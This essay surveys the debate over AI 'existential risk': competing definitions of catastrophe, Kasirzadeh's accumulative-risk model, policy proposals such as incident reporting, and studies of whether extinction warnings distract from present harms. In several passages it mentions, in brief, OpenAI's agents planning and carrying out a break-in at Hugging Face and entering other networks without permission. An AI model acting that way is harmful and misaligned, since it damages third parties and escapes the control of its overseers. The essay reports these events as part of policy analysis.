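As a hypothetical example, if the two probabilities were 12 and 9 percent, AI would add 3 percentage points. The difference could also be negative, for instance if vaccines designed with AI prevented more catastrophes than AI caused.

The tournament's organisers also used "catastrophe" for a much larger event than Marcus did. They meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people today. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubted that anything in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death, which killed about a fifth of the world's population, took decades. For comparison, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* puts the death toll of the Second World War at about 60 million.

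| Event | Share of humanity killed | At least 1%? | Over 10% within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | about 0.1% | No | No |
| Second World War | about 2.5% | Yes | No |
| Black Death | about 20% | Yes | No |
| A war today with the same death toll as the Second World War | about 0.7% | No | No |

A war that killed as many people as the Second World War would no longer count as a catastrophe by Marcus's definition, because the world's population has more than tripled since then. The definition also leaves unclear whether a six-year war is one "incident". Marcus wrote "say", so he probably meant the threshold as a rough figure. But people who compare their p(catastrophe) without agreeing on a threshold and a time limit will have the same trouble as people who compare their p(doom).

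The lower threshold gives forecasters some past cases to start from, because wars and epidemics have killed more than one percent of humanity before, although AI played no part in them. People may also disagree less about catastrophe than about extinction. In the tournament, the median expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was six times the median superforecaster's (6 percent versus 1 percent), but only about twice as high for catastrophe (20 percent versus 9 percent). However, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, so they might disagree more on Marcus's question than these totals suggest.

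Defining catastrophe by a death toll also leaves out much of what hype critics care about. Marcus imagined a world in which rich families hire human tutors and poor children get cheap AI tutors that make things up, and said that "you can have catastrophe without mass death". That world would not raise p(catastrophe) as he defined it.

### A wider meaning of "existential"

Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, objects to treating a threat as existential only when it reaches everyone. In a Slate interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said AI systems already put many people at risk. She named low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and those in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe: "Their existence is threatened or otherwise shaped and harmed". She argued that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged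 person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter yet.

Her argument is a good reason not to use "existential" as a synonym for "important". But "threatened or otherwise shaped and harmed" covers very different situations. A faulty algorithm that stops a disabled person's benefits may literally threaten that person's existence, whereas an algorithm that shapes what someone sees online seldom endangers their life. Most x-risk advocates would also deny that they want to wait for anything. They want governments to act early, and extinction would kill low-wage workers along with everyone else.

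The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) used the word in yet another sense. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, he called the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", meaning that AI could weaken abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. People who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who gets a loan will get worse at making such judgements themselves. Recommendation systems leave less room for the accidental discoveries people value, and if chatbots end writing assignments, teachers will lose a way of teaching critical thinking. Humanity would survive all this, he wrote, but in an impoverished form.

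Eisikovits also wrote, in July 2023, that AI was far from being able to plan the steps of a complicated scheme and had too little access to infrastructure to do much damage. That reassurance is now outdated, since OpenAI's agents planned and carried out a break-in at Hugging Face three years later. His worry about human abilities doesn't depend on AI being weak, though, and people can hand more judgements over to more capable systems. The article includes no measurements of how much skill people lose or whether they could get it back, so it doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent and drastic, as Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires.

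Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the requirement of permanence and changes the route. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, starts from the usual separation between existential and social risks. Hinton, for example, told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh replies that the harms Gebru studies could add up to the disaster Hinton fears. She calls an existential risk "decisive" if the disaster would be a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The risk is "accumulative" if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses and can't recover. She describes the accumulative route in these steps:

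1. Different AI systems cause local disruptions, which may be minor at first.
2. Each disruption spreads through the parts of society connected to that system. A superintelligence, by contrast, could reach everything at once.
3. Disruptions from different systems meet and amplify each other, and the combined effects outgrow the original ones.
4. As damage builds up, society loses its ability to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make existing problems worse.
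5. A triggering event, which a healthier society might have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

People who study each harm separately could miss the combined danger. Suppose that a huge blackout has a 1 percent chance of leading to collapse, and that each of five problems, such as mass unemployment or widespread distrust of the news, doubles that chance. Someone who studies only one of these problems will find that it raises the risk from 1 to 2 percent, but all five together double the risk five times, to 32 percent. If each problem instead added one percentage point, the total would be 6 percent. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends heavily on how the harms interact, which she wants researchers to study with computer simulations.

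She illustrates the steps with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

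The end of the story is the least convincing part. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived the collapse of past civilisations. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies were growing again within about a year of the Covid disruption. The blackout that triggers the collapse is also very large, so the story doesn't show that accumulated damage could turn a modest shock into a collapse.

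### Objections from both sides

X-risk advocates have a reason to resist these wider meanings. If "existential" can refer to extinction, a slow collapse, a benefit that was wrongly stopped or the decline of the student essay, someone who hears that AI poses an existential risk won't know whether the speaker thinks everyone could die. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves "existential catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and explicitly excludes a combination of events that together are bad.

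This objection is fair against Whittaker's and Eisikovits's uses of the word, but weaker against Kasirzadeh's. The collapse she describes would be as permanent as Ord's, and it seems arbitrary to call a disaster existential only if it happens quickly. X-risk advocates have themselves blurred the claim about extinction, since Bostrom's definition and the AI Impacts surveys both include outcomes that humanity would survive.

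Other hype critics have the opposite complaint, that even a redefined word keeps its old associations. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues this about the term "AI", which she regards as marketing. She writes that scientists who use it still benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction. If she is right, a critic who uses "existential risk" to mean unfair decisions about benefits may remind people of killer robots. In the newsletter piece *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject a similar compromise as an "untenable middle ground".

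Kasirzadeh's scenario gives these critics some support. In it, AI systems maintain and improve themselves by 2040, so anyone who adopts the scenario accepts much of what the industry promises, though not superintelligence. But a critic can describe permanent damage without the word "existential". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, warns that powerful AI could cause severe and "potentially irreversible harms". It also recommends that policymakers use prediction and analysis as well as evidence of past harm. The word "irreversible" describes what would make the outcome so bad without implying any particular kind of machine.

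### Policies that don't need a number

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes what governments should do without such estimates. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They don't expect everyone to accept this view, so they ask governments to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

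Safety audits pass this test if their everyday benefits alone exceed their cost. Other policies fail it because they make a disaster more likely. Suppose that releasing AI models openly has a net everyday benefit of 5 units, but multiplies the probability *p* of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm by 1.01. The expected loss grows by 0.01 × *p* × 1,000, or 10*p*, which is less than 5 only if *p* is below 50 percent. Someone with a higher p(doom) should oppose the release, even if they agree about all its everyday benefits.

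Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it. They call three kinds of resilience policy "no regret", because they would help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research and making developers disclose more
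- preparing for specific dangers with early warning systems, better defences, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

They also favour open models and competition between regulators, but accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. So a critic can't present the whole programme as equally suitable whatever the value of p(doom).

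Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay for better evidence. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More measurements won't settle a forecast of nuclear war, because it depends mostly on unpredictable events. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is more like the asteroid, because research might show that the true risk is zero. That sounds optimistic given their remark elsewhere in the essay that evidence is unlikely to resolve the two sides' differences in worldview.

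Some of the most prominent x-risk advocates have already accepted the "no regret" policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and three people who wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Bender and Hanna had mocked. The article, which contains no p(doom), grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test AI systems, and governments should have enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that the public should learn about safety incidents quickly.

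One of their shared forecasts is already in doubt. They expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, until it could do virtually everything the best humans can. OpenAI's agents have since spent days attacking Hugging Face. Audits and incident reports are robust policies because the case for them doesn't depend on that forecast, and the attack made that case stronger.

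The agreement doesn't extend to stopping or slowing the race to superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. The team has since published a plan in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as delaying superintelligence until 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because they think this would concentrate power and leave society badly prepared if the restrictions failed. "No regret" policies don't help governments choose between these positions.

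Agreement has not guaranteed action either. Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States, even on measures that both sides supported, such as audits. Resilience requires many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act, and the two suggested that a president may find it easier to restrict a handful of AI companies by decree.

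In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) tried to reframe the debate in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. STABL takes seriously both AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow that transformation. They think that many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only the power seriously, and that people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI take only the obstacles seriously.

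This way of sorting people is more informative than a p(doom) because it separates what someone expects AI to do from how quickly they expect society to change. It also lets a hype critic admit that AI is improving quickly without predicting either paradise or extinction. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test whether AI can automate AI research, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But the chart also contains a judgement. A union that resists automation may be protecting its members from a real harm, yet its place on the chart suggests that it has missed half the problem.

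### The example of incident reports

Almost everyone recommends incident reporting, so it is a good test of whether the vocabulary changes what a critic should recommend. The table applies each approach to one real case, the attack on Hugging Face, and two invented ones: a faulty system that stops disabled people's benefits, and a bank whose loan officers forget how to assess applicants because software does it for them.

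| Approach | Hugging Face attack | Stopped benefits | Lost skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(catastrophe) | Report as a warning sign | Leave out | Leave out |
| Whittaker's wider meaning | Report if it harmed vulnerable people | Report first | Leave out |
| Eisikovits's wider meaning | Leave out | Leave out | Measure with regular tests |
| Accumulative risk | Report | Report and compare with other sectors | Monitor |
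| "No regret" policies | Report | Report | Fund research |

A reporting rule based on p(catastrophe) has to cover events that might lead to 80 million deaths, since reports made after the deaths would come too late. It would therefore mostly require AI developers to report near misses. Whittaker's argument suggests a rule that also covers employers and public agencies and lets the people who were harmed file reports themselves. Incident reports don't suit Eisikovits's concern, because a loan officer's loss of the ability to judge can't be traced to a particular day.

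Accumulative risk requires the most elaborate system. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread from one bank to another. Even small incidents would have to be reported, because the danger comes from how they combine. She would add central oversight of the most advanced AI to deal with decisive risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reports, because the existing AI Incident Database relies on news stories and misses whatever journalists don't cover.

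The wording therefore changes who has to report, what they report and who compares the results, but most of these approaches support some duty to report. Nearly all of them also cover the sort of incident that companies are failing to report now. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents companies must report. Regulators could fix that by listing examples, such as an AI agent entering someone else's network without permission, and they wouldn't have to settle what "existential" means to do so.

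## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many hype critics think that talk of extinction uses up attention that present harms need. An incident-reporting rule can cover both a wrongly stopped benefit and an escaped AI agent, but newspapers, charitable foundations and parliaments can attend to only some problems at once. This distraction argument is separate from the complaint about criti-hype, because warnings could crowd out other problems even if they never helped to sell anything.

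Bender and Hanna argued in August 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cited harms that had already happened, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They wrote that reports from company laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that policymakers should rely on research into how AI hurts people now. The magazine's print edition titled the article "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Bender made the same case to the BBC in May 2026, saying that companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,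 Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The argument became prominent again that September, after Coxon's resignation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk were calling for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She thought talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms, whether or not the executives were sincere.

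Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that existential claims can create a smokescreen for present dangers even if nobody intends it, an idea he borrowed from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London. Ball wanted urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and political deepfakes. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, and he blamed journalists more. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had.

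Extinction may draw more attention than present harms because of the stories told about it. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but added that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Writers who make the distraction argument often combine several claims, which need different evidence.

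| Talk of extinction... | What would test the claim |
|---|---|
| makes people worry less about present harms | Experiments that show warnings to some people and not to others |
| takes space in the news from present harms | Counts of stories before and after a wave of warnings |
| draws money and experts away from present harms | Records of grants, jobs and research topics |
| turns lawmakers away from present harms | Comparisons of agendas and laws with the harms people have documented |

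Talk of extinction could draw funding away from present harms without making the public less worried about them. For example, a foundation might stop funding research on biased software even if no member of the public had become less worried about it.

### What happens to a reader's concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They were not trying to promote extinction warnings. Hoes called the subject "sci-fi doom" in her post announcing the results, which is reprinted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

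The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

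Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. They used all three measures in the third. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

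| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
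| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. About three of them would pass the usual 5 percent standard by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted the p-values. Only three of the ten results in the table still pass after the adjustment, and all three are increases. The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. In the first experiment they also made it seem more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if they drew attention away from present harms.

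The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just fails the standard. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this. Based on its published figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. But luck may not fully explain the difference, because the second experiment was the only one with British participants, and each of them rated one statement about each kind of outcome instead of all the statements.

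In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

These results are strong evidence against a simple version of the first claim, that readers who hear about extinction promptly stop caring about bias. Hoes described the results carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. The post that reprinted her announcement went too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

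Five headlines can't show what months of coverage would do, or whether the effect would last until the next day. The control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing a few more. Participants could rate every harm a 10 without having to choose between them, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which are closer to real choices, but the article reports only the ratings.

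### News stories and searches

There is much less evidence about the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort news coverage of AI's negative effects by type of risk. Existential risks accounted for 1,647 items, or about 3.5 percent. Harm from AI laws and policies themselves came up nearly twice as often.

Extinction therefore did not dominate the coverage in that collection. But such a count can give a front-page story the same weight as a minor one, and it doesn't show what editors would have published instead. The count also came out well before Coxon's post and the coverage that followed. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied public discussion of AI on a large scale. One study it cites, by Fast and Horvitz, covered 30 years of the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside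 hopes for benefits such as better health care. When a subject gets more coverage overall, several themes within it can get more coverage at the same time.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the prominent warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Judging by searches, a present harm drew public attention to regulation after two years of extinction warnings had not.

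In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the x-risk advocates than to their critics, looked for signs of distraction. He compared Google searches before and after that spring, when the pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement were in the news. He also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally.

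For ten of the 14 people, organisations and topics he checked, Grunewald found no effect distinguishable from zero. The other four results were mixed. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and for AI ethics by 0.1. Grunewald named only copyright as a topic that might have lost attention to existential risk, although his margin of error for AI ethics, from −0.24 to −0.02, also excludes zero.

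This could mean the argument over extinction made some critics better known without doing the same for the problems they study. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender also gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around that time. But the model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, and a lawsuit or a product launch could easily have done so. Grunewald himself called the evidence weak. Actual searches for copyright and AI ethics both rose over the period, so at most they rose less than they would have otherwise.

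### Grants and careers

Buolamwini said in October 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Grunewald checked grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of organisations that work on present harms. The table shows three cases in which a foundation funded the same organisation before and after the warnings.

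| Foundation and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.44m |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00m over 3 years | $0.33m | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.10m | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.18m |

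Both Ford grants date from August 2023, after the busiest months of extinction coverage. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they didn't say over how many years.

So these organisations did not lose money in the way we would expect if the distraction argument were right. The figures are not a full answer to Buolamwini, though. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings had much effect. They might also have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction. And the table covers a few well-known groups with established supporters, so a new organisation looking for its first grant could have fared differently.

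Grunewald's figures don't cover expertise, where a trade-off seems most likely. A graduate student can worry about both extinction and biased benefits software, but can't write a full-time thesis on each. In 2023 the Washington Post described how universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", in an article that *Big bang, low bar* criticises for dismissing the danger. To show that this focus on extinction harmed research on present problems, somebody would have to find out what the students would have done otherwise. Some might have studied discrimination, but others might have gone to work for an AI company.

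### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. They built a formal version from these sources. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
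3. It leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues examined those. For each effect, they asked whether it was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

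Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives were also prominent, but executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated policy debates by playing down risks.

They found little sign that companies kept steering discussion towards the future. For instance, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

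Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the second premise in its strong form, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. They accepted that there could be some trade-offs. For example, somebody worried about discrimination might want companies to remove bias from training data, which would probably do little to prevent extinction. They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

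That verdict on their argument is fair, but talk of extinction could still distract people in other ways, even if none of the four effects is real. Their list doesn't include news coverage or researchers' careers. They also took much of their evidence about attention and funding from Grunewald, so their paper adds little independent support on those points. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

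Their method is useful for testing Lennard's suspicion about timing. The executives did speak about extinction when data centres were unpopular, but Coxon's resignation had just put extinction in the news and reporters were asking about it. To show that the executives wanted to change the subject, Lennard would need evidence such as internal messages, or a pattern in which companies raise extinction whenever they are criticised for something else.

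### Who sets the agenda

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a distraction that could exist even if the public worried no less about present harms. They reviewed 167 academic papers, sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, and found that researchers had documented discrimination, privacy violations, the exploitation of workers and the use of natural resources. In their view, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7 talks known as the Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes instead. They call this mismatch a "visibility gap".

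Their paper contains the best reply to Hoes and Gilardi's, though it came out ten months earlier. The few officials who set the agenda for an international meeting have far more influence than an ordinary newspaper reader, and a survey of the public cannot show what those officials left out.

However, a review of academic papers shows what researchers had documented, not how much time officials gave to each kind of risk. Grunewald supplied a little evidence about officials' time. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. He counted this as some evidence of distraction. The organisers had explained that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with present harms, which is a reasonable division of work if those processes do deal with them.

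Present harms did get some attention from policymakers in the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

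### Which warnings win support for regulation?

Many critics want new laws, so it matters to them whether mentioning extinction would help or hurt. The ideal experiment would give some people a message about extinction and others a message about present harms, then compare the two groups' support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi came close to this in their second experiment, which included questions about AI policy, but they don't report the answers in their article.

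Trippenbach and colleagues ran the closest comparison. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They call it the worst theme "across all demographics", but they also report that it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

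This method makes the messages compete, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not. But it measures only which message people prefer. The least popular message might still persuade some of them, and the most popular might not change anyone's mind about regulation. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

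Trippenbach and colleagues, who are not hype critics, consider extinction a real possibility. They recommend talking about jobs and children as a better way to win support for laws that would also reduce that risk. If they are right, people who warn about extinction need the public to worry about present harms and have little reason to distract anyone from them.

Messages about existential risk can also increase support for regulation by themselves. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, they did so whether their tone was frightening or hopeful. The frightening version raised people's sense of danger most, but the hopeful one increased support more, partly because it convinced people that regulation could work. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that vivid stories raise concern, especially if they show people affected by the danger.

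Comparisons with other disasters may be less effective. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people replied that AI was "nothing compared to wars or pandemics". Rethink Priorities pointed out that these people might still support action on AI, since they objected only to the comparison.

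Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the best evidence about who should deliver a warning. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In July 2026 the firm told groups of conservatives and liberals that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to them, and many were horrified.

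The attack may not explain the whole difference, because these were focus groups rather than a controlled experiment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. One result from the first round helps hype critics. Participants supported six policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack was a break-in with a real victim, and so a present harm, but x-risk advocates also treat it as a sign of worse to come. That makes it hard to place on either side of the distraction argument. A critic who explains what OpenAI did wrong can address both concerns without taking attention from either.

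None of these studies tested a warning from a known sceptic. Listeners might trust Gary Marcus more than Sam Altman on extinction, because Marcus has no AI company to promote. Or they might conclude that if even Marcus is worried, AI must be more powerful than they thought. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to a sceptic, an executive or no one.

### Four verdicts

Critics shouldn't tell audiences that hearing about extinction makes the public stop caring about bias or fraud. An occasional warning probably doesn't have that effect on individuals, and the effect of years of repeated warnings is still unknown.

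The claim that talk of extinction reduces news coverage of present harms is unproven. Extinction can fill the front pages for a week, as it did in September 2026, without reducing that coverage over a year. Researchers could check by counting stories about subjects such as policing or benefits software before and after that week.

The claim about money looks wrong for the best-known organisations in 2023, but there isn't enough evidence to say the same of the whole field or of later years. The claim about expertise is more plausible, since people can't work full time on two problems, but no good data support it.

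The claim that talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention away from present harms is partly right. Present harms were a minor part of the UK summit's discussions of risk, but American politicians continued to act on them in 2023 and 2024. A critic who makes this claim should therefore name the meeting or law that left present harms out.

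## How has the language of extinction shaped public debate since 2023?

The first famous AI warning of 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which in late March called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not contain the word "extinction". Its most alarming phrase, "loss of control of our civilization", came in the last of four questions, the first two of which were about propaganda and jobs. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus.

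The institute cited a dozen books and papers as evidence that AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". One was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had warned that people would imagine a mind behind a language model's text, but not that the model might take over.

All four replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), accusing the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" obscured the role of the companies that build the systems. They wanted laws to make those companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

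Their complaint that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" goes too far. The letter raised two of the harms they listed, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. It asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and insisted that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But it did not address two others, the exploitation of workers and the taking of other people's data.

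Mitchell made the more practical objection that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4", so a laboratory could not tell which projects to stop, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. No leading laboratory announced a pause. The critics' reply probably had little to do with that, since the companies had strong commercial reasons to carry on.

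At the White House on the day of the reply, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked about extinction, quoting an expert's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, chuckled, as did others in the room, according to *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). When the subject came up there again two months later, nobody laughed. The difference is an unreliable measure of changing opinion, because Jean-Pierre had been laughing partly at Doocy's delivery, which she called "quite something".

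### One sentence about extinction

Between those two briefings, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company, especially after it forced out Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Mitchell's complaint was about whose warnings people had listened to, and it would be valid even if Hinton's fears were justified.

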